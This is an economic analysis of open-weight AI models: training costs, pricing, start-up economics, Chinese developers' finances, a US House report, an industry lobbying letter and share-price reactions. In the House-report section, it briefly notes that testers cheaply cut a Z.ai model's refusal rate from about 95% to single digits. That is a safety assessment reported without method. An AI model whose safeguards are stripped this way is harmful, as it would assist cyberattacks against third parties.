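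Token sales would have to become very large to matter to Meta. It plans up to $145 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Raises CapEx up to $145B, Microsoft Copilot Sales Up 33%* (2026). At July's price, Meta would have to sell about 340 trillion output tokens to cover 1% of that. In one week of November 2026, OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens for all developers, most of them probably input tokens.

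Apple also benefits from the release. Meta optimised Muse Spark Open for Apple's desktop computers, and two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) cites Apple's figure of just over 36 tokens per second on four Macs. At that speed, an agent would need about 46 minutes to write 100,000 tokens, compared with four minutes on Amazon's standard service for Ergo. Few businesses will find that fast enough for long tasks, but those that do must buy several expensive computers from Apple, whose power Zuckerberg had complained about.

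### OpenAI's gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes. That January, after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

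OpenAI said the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matched o4-mini, which cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Hosts such as Together AI sold gpt-oss-120b for $0.15 and $0.60. At those prices, the lease summary from the first section costs 1.1 cents with o4-mini and 0.15 cents with gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI was undercutting its own product. But two days later it released o4-mini's replacements, GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5 mini, which would do the summary for 0.35 cents.

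OpenAI did not itself sell access to gpt-oss, and the Apache licence gives it no right to a share of what hosts earn, so it made almost nothing directly from the models. In its announcement, it suggested that the models would help customers who could not afford paid ones or had to keep data on their own machines, and it recommended its paid models to everyone who wanted images, built-in tools or an easier start. OpenAI can reasonably hope that some users of the free models will later pay, but it gave no numbers to support this.

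OpenAI's clearest gain from its free gpt-oss models was access to Amazon's customers. Amazon offered them on Bedrock from the day they were released, when OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still kept its paid models off Amazon's cloud. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion computing contract with Amazon, and in 2026 Amazon began selling OpenAI's paid models too. The free models may have helped the two companies get used to working together, though OpenAI needed computing power so badly that it would probably have signed the contract anyway.

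### Google's Gemma

Google began publishing small models under the name Gemma in February 2024, nine months after the leak of a memo in which Luke Sernau urged the company to learn from open developers. The Gemma models use the same research as Google's closed Gemini models. Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has up to 27 billion parameters and runs on a single chip. Two weeks later, Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model, but did not release its weights.

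Google counted more than 100 million downloads of Gemma in its first year and 60,000 modified versions made by outsiders. This shows that developers were interested, but Google did not report any income from them. Many people run Gemma on their own computers or phones, where it brings in no hosting revenue. It may help Google in other ways, for example by making Android phones more useful or by introducing developers to Google's cloud, where they can rent chips to run it.

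The clearest benefit is that Google can use work on its open Gemma models in its own products. Gemma 3n, a version for phones, has the same design as a generation of Gemini Nano, the model Google builds into Android. When outsiders find faults in Gemma or ways to make it run faster, Google can apply what they learn to its own phones. Google hasn't published an estimate of what this is worth.

Gemma has also embarrassed Google. In autumn 2025, the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. It removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

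### What did the releases cost?

Training costs varied greatly between the three companies. Meta and OpenAI published the chip time for some of their models. For Gemma 3, an estimate is possible from its size and the 14 trillion tokens it was trained on, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An Nvidia H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 1.6 million hours. Google used its own chips, so the H100 figure is only an equivalent. The table is based on an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour for all three.

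| Model | H100 chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (all three sizes, 2024) | 39.3 million | $118 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.1 million | $6.3 million |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | About 1.6 million | About $4.7 million |

The table leaves out salaries, data, experiments and failed attempts, which would add a lot to these figures. It also leaves out the cost of the larger model whose output Google used for part of Gemma 3's training.

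Even so, Meta would have spent most of the money it put into Llama anyway, because it needed a similar model for its own apps whether or not it released the weights. OpenAI had no such use for gpt-oss, so the whole cost came from the decision to publish, but $6.3 million is very little for a company that later lost $13.5 billion in a single quarter. Both companies could afford to release models without earning anything from them, so the fact that they did is weak evidence that the releases were profitable.

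A firm could lose more money by helping competitors than it spent training the models it gave away. OpenAI forbids its paying customers from using its models' answers to build competing models, and shows them only a summary of the models' reasoning. The gpt-oss models come with no such ban and show their reasoning in full, so competitors may legally train on it. But these models were already worse than GPT-5 in the week they came out, which limits what competitors can learn from them. Gemma's small size similarly limits its value to competitors.

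Llama 3.1 gave competitors more, because it was close to the best closed models of its time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could offer it to their cloud customers, even if some paid Meta a share of the revenue. Nvidia built several of its early Nemotron models by modifying Llama, including one based on the largest version, which had taken Meta 30.8 million chip-hours to train. By 2026 Nvidia was giving away Nemotron models it had trained from scratch, and these now compete with Muse Spark Open for developers.

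## Do free models help small companies against large ones?

Good free models help start-ups that build applications, because these companies would otherwise have to pay for access to a model. Start-ups that train models to sell now have to compete with free downloads. Application start-ups also depend on these model developers, because someone has to pay for the next free model.

### What application makers gain

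Many application makers buy model access from a company that also competes with them. Anthropic, for instance, sells access to Claude to makers of programming tools and also sells its own tool, Claude Code. At the prices in the earlier cloud example, an outside toolmaker pays $100 for work that costs the model's developer $20 in computing when its own tool does it. An open-weight model that does the work for $16 removes this disadvantage, at least on tasks it can do well enough.

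Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two committees of the US House of Representatives examined this in a 2026 investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified it. Moonshot then said that Anysphere had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under a commercial partnership, so Moonshot may have earned money from it.

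A rough estimate of the saving is possible. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The method used earlier for Gemma gives

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

or about $6.2 million of rented chips. Anysphere had to pay for its own further training, but it avoided at least that much, as well as the salaries and failed experiments behind the base model.

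Other application makers use a closed model for hard work and an open-weight one for easy work, as Harvey does in its software for lawyers. If 60% of the work is easy and the open-weight model costs a sixth as much, this halves the company's bill.

Large companies use free models too. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model answers guests and hosts about 80,000 times a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. If each summary takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, a year of summaries at the prices given earlier would cost about $411,000 with GPT-5 and $38,000 with a cheap open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b. The saving would pay for two or three engineers at a start-up, but Airbnb has revenue of more than $11 billion a year and probably cares more about being able to customise the model.

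The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* repeats an estimate that around 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. The figure seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm a16z, who was talking only about start-ups that already used open models. He put those at 20% to 30% of all start-ups, so 16% to 24% of all start-ups would be using Chinese models.

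### Who keeps the saving?

Suppose a small company charges $100 for its application. It pays $40 for a closed model and $50 for everything else, which leaves a profit of $10. If it halves its model bill, its profit rises to $30. But its competitors can do the same, and if they compete hard on price, the application will eventually sell for $80. The company's profit then returns to $10, and its customers get the whole saving.

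A start-up keeps more of the saving if it has something that competitors can't copy, such as its own data. Aspiring for Intelligence's *Open Weights, Many Winners* makes this argument and predicts that companies that only resell access to a model, or add a little software to one, will lose out. A free model makes such a business cheaper to start but also easier to copy.

Free models also do little to help a small company against a larger one in the same business. Suppose fine-tuning and testing a model costs $100,000. That is a tenth of a cent per request for a company that handles 100 million requests, but ten cents for one that handles a million.

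The option of switching to a free model can help even companies that stay with a closed one. A large customer can use it to negotiate a discount. A start-up with a small bill usually pays the list price, so it benefits only when competition lowers the price for everyone.

### Stability AI and Mistral

Companies that train open-weight models have a harder time. In August 2022 Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion, a free model that turns text into pictures. It quickly became popular, but other companies could build products on it without paying Stability. Forbes reported that Stability expected $11 million of revenue in 2023, against $99 million for rented computing and $54 million for wages and other running costs.

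Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. New investors rescued the company three months later with about $80 million, and its suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt. Stability then changed its licence so that businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue have to pay.

Mistral has done better by giving away some models and selling others. It kept the weights of Mistral Medium 3 private in May 2025, then published the weights of the larger Mistral Large 3 that December. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Some European governments and businesses want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese, and Mistral has few competitors for those customers.

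Mistral still depends on investors. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025.

### What Chinese developers earn

The most capable open-weight models now come mainly from China, where several young companies have published some figures or had them leaked. The table combines figures from two Chinese reports, LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* on Moonshot's planned share sale and TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* on DeepSeek's latest fundraising.

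| Developer | Actual revenue in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 954 million yuan ($142 million), January to June | $1.6 billion in August |
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | Over $800 million in August |
| DeepSeek | About 475 million yuan ($71 million), January to July | $1 billion by October |
| Moonshot | Not published | Over $300 million in June |

The two columns differ greatly. Z.ai's $1.6 billion works out to $133 million a month, nearly as much as it earned in the entire first half. According to LatePost, the "ARR" these companies report can mean either steady subscription income or a projection from all recent income, including one-off projects. Z.ai and MiniMax have not made clear which they mean, so their actual revenue is more reliable.

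Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek together had about $330 million in revenue in the periods shown, less than Anthropic had in three days of its second quarter. Many users of their models pay another host or run the models themselves.

Z.ai and MiniMax published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million, although most of the loss was an accounting loss on investors' preferred shares.

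DeepSeek is the clearest example of the problem. According to TMTPost, over seven months of 2026 it had about 212 million yuan left after paying the direct cost of its services, or 44.6% of its revenue. That covered about 2% of the 11 billion yuan it spent on AI infrastructure in the same period. Its net loss was only a little over 700 million yuan, presumably because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years.

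### DeepSeek raises its prices

On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised the prices of its V4 models and began charging twice as much at busy times. Mozilla calls this the first increase in the list price of an open model. The table shows prices per million output tokens from Rai (2026), *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*.

| Model | Before | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
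| V4-Flash | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 |
| V4-Pro | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 |

A small company that buys a billion output tokens a month from DeepSeek's V4-Flash now pays $660 to $1,320 instead of $280. The same number of tokens from Anthropic's Fable 5 would have cost $50,000 in August. The price increase hurts a company that makes very little on each answer, but it hardly changes the choice between DeepSeek and an expensive closed model.

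If half of the output falls in peak hours, the average price of V4-Flash rose from $0.28 to $0.99. DeepSeek would lose revenue only if customers cut their use by more than 72%. Its annualised revenue of $1 billion is $83 million a month, more than its total revenue from January to July, so DeepSeek must have reached that level after July. The price rise probably explains much of the growth.

Other hosts can undercut DeepSeek, since anyone can download its models. Hosts outside China may also have cheaper machines. TMTPost reports that a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips costs about 19 million yuan ($2.8 million) in China, more than five times the price in most countries.

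DeepSeek said the new prices would "allocate resources more reasonably". Higher charges at busy times should persuade some customers to move their work to quieter hours, and a company whose machines are full loses little if customers go elsewhere. The price rise is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek is short of computing capacity than that it has power over its customers.

### Who will pay for the next free model?

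Small companies that release free models currently rely mostly on investors for funding. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in which Tencent and the battery maker CATL were leading investors. A second round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. That would last more than five years at the rate DeepSeek spent on infrastructure from January to July, though the company will probably spend faster.

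Technology companies supplied 41.9% of DeepSeek's second funding round, state investors 27% and venture capital 26.5%, according to TMTPost. The technology companies include the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker CXMT, the phone maker vivo and several firms with popular apps. Most sell something that people may want more of when AI is cheap. Lerner and Tirole thought companies in this position would spend too little on open projects unless they formed a consortium, and DeepSeek's list of investors looks rather like one. The companies may also simply expect the shares to rise.

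Most investors in DeepSeek's first funding round gave up their voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. They therefore can't easily force the founder, Liang Wenfeng, to stop publishing weights, but he could choose to stop.

Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, and the company wants to raise $3 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A valuation of $50 billion is about 167 times its annualised revenue in June, so its new shareholders will expect it to earn far more.

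Moonshot has also been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of their revenue from hosting Kimi. Tencent's technology news service reported in August that Moonshot wanted 30%. In the earlier example, a cloud company sold open-weight work for $16, spent $12 on computing and kept $4. A 30% share of $16 is $4.80, which is more than the $4 profit. To keep its $4, the company would have to raise its price to about $22.90. Small customers would then pay for some of Moonshot's training through their hosting bills, though the work would still cost much less than the $100 charged for the closed model.

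In the United States, large firms pay for most of the leading open-weight models. Nvidia, Amazon and Meta train their own, and Nvidia also invests in smaller developers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, says it is uncertain whether the developers' business strategies are viable in the long term. Free models are unlikely to stop appearing soon, because so many of those paying for them have other reasons to do so, but small buyers have little influence over those reasons.

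### Are developers withholding their best models?

In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the programmer Martin Alderson argued that the supply of free models was already shrinking. Alibaba had begun to release some models first, or only, as a paid service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Mistral had restricted commercial use of some models, and Meta had stopped publishing weights altogether. DeepSeek's licences, however, had become more permissive.

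Several releases since then suggest the opposite. Meta has published the weights of Muse Glimmer and of a later version of Muse Spark, but not those of its most capable model, Muse Wonder. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba reportedly published Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, in August 2026. Companies still publish very capable models, but they increasingly keep something back or ask large users to pay.

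Governments could also stop releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that China will apply different rules to different models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing had let Moonshot publish a model as capable as Kimi K3.

Alderson compares open-weight models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to charge less for old treatments and earn their money from new ones. If the best free models stopped improving, closed developers could gradually raise their prices. In the earlier pricing example, a closed developer could charge up to 86. If the value of its lead over the best free model then grew by 10 every three months, it could charge up to 126 after a year. Models that people had already downloaded would still hold down the price of easy work.

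### Does openness strengthen the largest firms?

Some researchers think free models help large companies more than small ones. Widder, West and Whittaker made the best-known version of this argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023). A start-up can download a model, but it still needs computing power to run it, data to improve it and a way to reach customers, and a few large firms control all three. Those firms can also use outsiders' work on open tools and cite openness as an argument against regulation.

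Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, examines the same problem using the idea of a value chain, the series of companies that each add something to a product before it reaches a customer. He compares publishing a model to outsourcing, because other companies then do some of the work of adapting it and turning it into products. The developer may still influence those companies through its licence, tools and hosting. Foster notes that open-source software already runs many of the most profitable cloud services and online platforms, so free software evidently didn't stop large firms from dominating them. But he also thinks that even partly open models can help others learn and cut their costs, especially while developers are competing for global leadership.

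The critics are right about computing power. Even Moonshot, which ran short of it after releasing Kimi K3, has turned to the largest American cloud providers to reach more customers.

The argument is weaker for the models themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot both began in 2023 and have since overtaken Meta's open models. Large firms can buy shares in such companies, as Alibaba and Tencent have done, but they did not keep DeepSeek and Moonshot out of the market.

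Free models also show little sign so far of locking customers in. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one inside a larger system would take up to six months. Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of books on programming, argues that easy replacement matters more than a model's licence. Unix, an early operating system, attracted many outside contributors despite its proprietary licence because programmers could easily add their own tools. He sees the same advantage in the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI applications to data and other software. On this view, a start-up can be safer with a closed model it can replace in a day than with a free one built deeply into its product.

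Competition authorities see both benefits and risks in open-weight models. In July 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that these models could reduce costs and give buyers more choice. A year earlier, they had warned that a company might publish a model to attract developers and close it once they depended on it. This tactic works poorly when developers can switch to another free model, and many had already moved to Chinese models that run on the same software by the time Meta kept its newest weights private in 2026.

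The UK's Competition and Markets Authority wants the market to keep both open and closed models. In April 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that these firms could use their control of computing, data and routes to customers to limit competition. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that cloud companies' deals with OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend much of the investment on the investors' clouds. Free models don't remove any of these advantages, though they give a start-up more choice of models and of companies to run them.

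### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees concluded that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China, 2026). Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In the ranking the committees used, which predates Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

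Use of these models is hard to track because it involves few payments. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, but DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Each cost at least $5,000 to run, for a minimum total of only $125,000.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that Chinese developers lose money, with state support, to make customers dependent, and that they are now raising prices and tightening licences. DeepSeek's price rise fits this account. But a company can download an open-weight model and have another firm run it, which Huawei's customers could not do with their equipment. DoorDash's answer also suggests that replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing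 phone equipment, provided the company knows where it is using one. A start-up that buys software from another company may not know which model the software uses, as Cursor's users didn't.

Security is a stronger reason for concern. The committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also cite an assessment of Z.ai's newest model, which can carry out entire cyberattacks. Testers spent about $4,400 to reduce the share of harmful requests it refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, but it doesn't remove faults in the model itself, which a small company is less able than Airbnb to test for.

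### What would the proposed limits cost small buyers?

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, though they do not propose banning them from all American businesses. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The Department of Homeland Security had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' computer systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The White House was considering the milder step of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

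*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say such pressure will raise costs for American companies and consumers. Whether costs rise depends on which model a company would have to give up. Ergo costs $3 per million output tokens, 2.3 to 4.5 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Flash. But Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10, so a company switching from Kimi to Ergo would pay 70% less, though for a model that did worse on most of the public tests shown earlier.

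The paperwork would be a bigger burden for small companies. If tracing the models in a product costs $20,000 in legal and engineering work, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year and 0.002% for one that earns $1 billion. A start-up with no government customers might still have to trace its models, because a larger company that sells to the government could demand the list from all its suppliers.

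Limits on Chinese models would also send some small buyers to open-weight models from Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The chairmen want the government to buy products from American developers of open-weight models and give them access to federal computing. This could help small developers such as Thinking Machines Lab, which has released the open-weight model Inkling, if the largest firms don't take most of the computing and contracts.

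## What do lobbying and share prices reveal about who gains?

Managers and investors estimate for themselves who gains from free models. Managers lobby for rules they expect to help their firms, and investors sell shares when they expect a firm to earn less. Either group can be wrong or have other motives. In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 prompted both a lobbying campaign and a fall in share prices.

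### The July 2026 letter

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had discussed putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List the year before, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their models. After Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused it of using distillation to train the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and said officials had found traces of American models in Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

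On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. They argued that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, and save expensive models for the hardest problems. They said open weights also help customers avoid depending on one supplier, and increase competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. Nvidia has little reason to want more competition in chips, but it may think the extra demand for them is worth the risk.

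Most of the first 25 signatories sell chips, servers, cloud services, business software or security, or invest in start-ups. Meta was already charging for Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, and Microsoft was reselling OpenAI's models, although Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the signatories sold a closed frontier model.

Amazon, Google and OpenAI later signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories, including the chip makers AMD and Intel, model-hosting companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, and DoorDash, which uses Chinese models.

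| Company | How open-weight models affect its income | Position on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More demand for chips | First 25 |
| Meta | Cheaper AI for its apps, but more competition for its closed models | First 25 |
| Microsoft | More hosting, but fewer sales of OpenAI's models | First 25 |
| Amazon | More hosting, but a threat to its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Signed later |
| Google | More hosting, but more competition for Gemini | Signed later |
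| OpenAI | More competition for its closed models | Signed later |
| Anthropic | More competition for its closed models | Did not sign, but opposed a ban |

According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, how a company makes money can help predict its position on open models. This works well for Nvidia and for the companies that host open models, but less well for Microsoft. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising the letter, though other accounts say that Nvidia's Jensen Huang led it. Microsoft has more to lose than Amazon when customers switch to free models, but it may have expected them to switch anyway, or wanted to depend less on OpenAI.

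### Why did OpenAI sign?

OpenAI is the clearest exception, since it makes its money mainly by selling closed models. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI signed the letter within days, even though it had also warned against distillation, which the letter defends.

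An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese models was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for evaluating new models. OpenAI had not explained how that framework would treat open weights, so it could sign a letter against premature restrictions and still support restrictions it considered timely.

OpenAI also had its own free models to protect, and customers who wanted them. When it announced plans for an open model, industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that businesses wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models for many uses. Naveen Rao of Databricks said value was moving from models to the applications built on them. If OpenAI agreed, it had less to fear from free models than its current income suggests.

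A signature costs a company almost nothing, so it is weaker evidence than the money Nvidia and Amazon have spent on models to give away. Signing a statement against a ban also doesn't show that free models raise a firm's profits. A cloud company might prefer every good model to be closed, but still oppose a ban that would force it to withdraw models its customers already use.

### Anthropic's argument

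Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in the company's statement that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition. He opposed a ban because he thought it would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most.

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Such a government could train a model in secret, so this danger hardly depends on whether Chinese companies publish theirs. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argues that open weights make such attacks more likely because a developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use, and safeguards are hard to enforce. But the attackers are unlikely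 to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them.

Amodei instead wants to keep powerful chips and chip-making equipment out of China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access to AI and give customers more control. But he doubts their claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he thinks a capable model could help someone quickly turn a biological virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

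Safeguards were removed cheaply from Z.ai's newest model, which gives Amodei's view some support. The signatories also have some support, because Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

Amodei's proposals could also help Anthropic commercially. Fewer chips and less distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Safety tests would apply to Anthropic too, but a strict regulator might approve a closed model and reject an equally capable open one, because the closed model's developer can monitor it and correct problems later. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

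Amodei may still be right about biological weapons, even though his argument suits Anthropic's business. Nvidia's claim that openness improves security suits its business too. A company's profit from an argument is a good reason to check the argument against independent evidence, but it isn't evidence for or against it. The best sign that Anthropic wasn't simply protecting its income is that it opposed the ban on business use, even though the ban would have removed some of its cheapest competitors.

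### Nvidia's record loss

The largest share-price falls after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025 came a week later. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, and the company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* reports that the chip companies Broadcom and Marvell fell 17.4% and 19.1%. The complement argument implies the opposite, that a free model should make chips more valuable.

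R1 was unusually cheap to run as well as free to download. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). DeepSeek also reported spending only about $5.6 million to train R1's base model, excluding earlier research and experiments. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had expected.

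A simple example shows how this could hide a benefit from openness. Suppose a chip maker's profit depends on total computing, which starts at 100. Investors think that free weights will raise AI use by 20%. They also think that the new model halves the computing needed for each answer, and that the lower cost will raise use by a further third:

100 × 1.2 × 1.333 × 0.5 = 80

The shares fall 20%, although free weights alone would have raised them by 20%. Anyone who sees only the fall can't tell which beliefs caused it. Investors may also have changed their minds about competition from Chinese chips, future export controls, or how quickly other investors would sell.

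The timing also suggests that share prices don't always respond immediately to new facts. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, but public attention grew just before the fall, when DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Sunday, January 26.

Some people thought at the time that investors had made a mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, argued that cheaper computing would expand the market for it. In *AI stock rout*, Morningstar kept its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share because it expected large customers to keep buying all the chips they could get. The shares had fallen in a day from about $143, 10% above that estimate, to $118.50, 9% below it.

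### What happened to Nvidia's shares afterwards?

The January fall took Nvidia's value below $3 trillion, according to Baystreet's *Nvidia’s Market Cap Drops By A Record $589 Billion*. The recovery was slow at first. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) reported a rise of 2% in choppy trading the day after the fall. After another sharp fall in April, when new US tariffs alarmed investors, Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion in July 2025 and $5 trillion that October.

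Investors who sold in January because they expected chip demand to collapse were therefore wrong, at least over the following year. But the recovery doesn't show that free models helped Nvidia. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, links the recovery to multibillion-dollar investment plans by OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

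### Companies that use AI gained

An event study compares how shares moved around an announcement with how they would normally have moved. Zhao (2026), in *Open-source generative AI and firm value*, used this method to study R1's effect on companies that use AI rather than build it. In an earlier draft, Zhao (2025) identified these companies by counting references to generative AI in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024. The study then measured returns over the six trading days from January 21 to 28, after subtracting the part explained by the overall market and by differences in company size and valuation.

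The shares of companies that had discussed generative AI did 1.2% better than those of companies that hadn't. Zhao's draft values this at $200.4 billion across 733 companies, about a third of what Nvidia lost in one day. The effect was larger for companies that were short of money or had more confidential information to protect, which should benefit most from a cheap model they can run themselves. The gain did not reverse over the following month. Model providers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on the same measure.

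These results fit the idea that application companies gain when models become cheap. But like Nvidia's fall, they can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of price, because R1 was both cheap and open. A closed model at the same price might also have helped many of these companies. The 4.6% loss combines sellers of models with sellers of chips, so it can't show how much free models hurt closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, the most obvious potential losers, had no publicly traded shares.

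Donald Trump began his second term on the day DeepSeek released R1. To check whether politics explained the result, Zhao repeated the test with companies that had talked about tariffs or the election, and found no significant effect.

### Kimi K3 hurt other developers more than chip makers

K3 was a different kind of surprise because it was open-weight but not especially cheap. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, only 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If efficiency was the main reason for the fall in Nvidia's share price in 2025, K3 should have lowered the price less.

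The table shows Taboga's figures for both releases. Each is the change in closing price from the first day to the last.

| Shares | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
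| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |

Nvidia did fall much less, while Z.ai lost more than a third of its value. Before K3, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as another strong model offered at existing prices, which mainly threatened developers with little else to sell. Alibaba also publishes leading open-weight models, but its shopping and cloud businesses can profit from them. It had invested in Moonshot too, so it stood to gain from K3's success.

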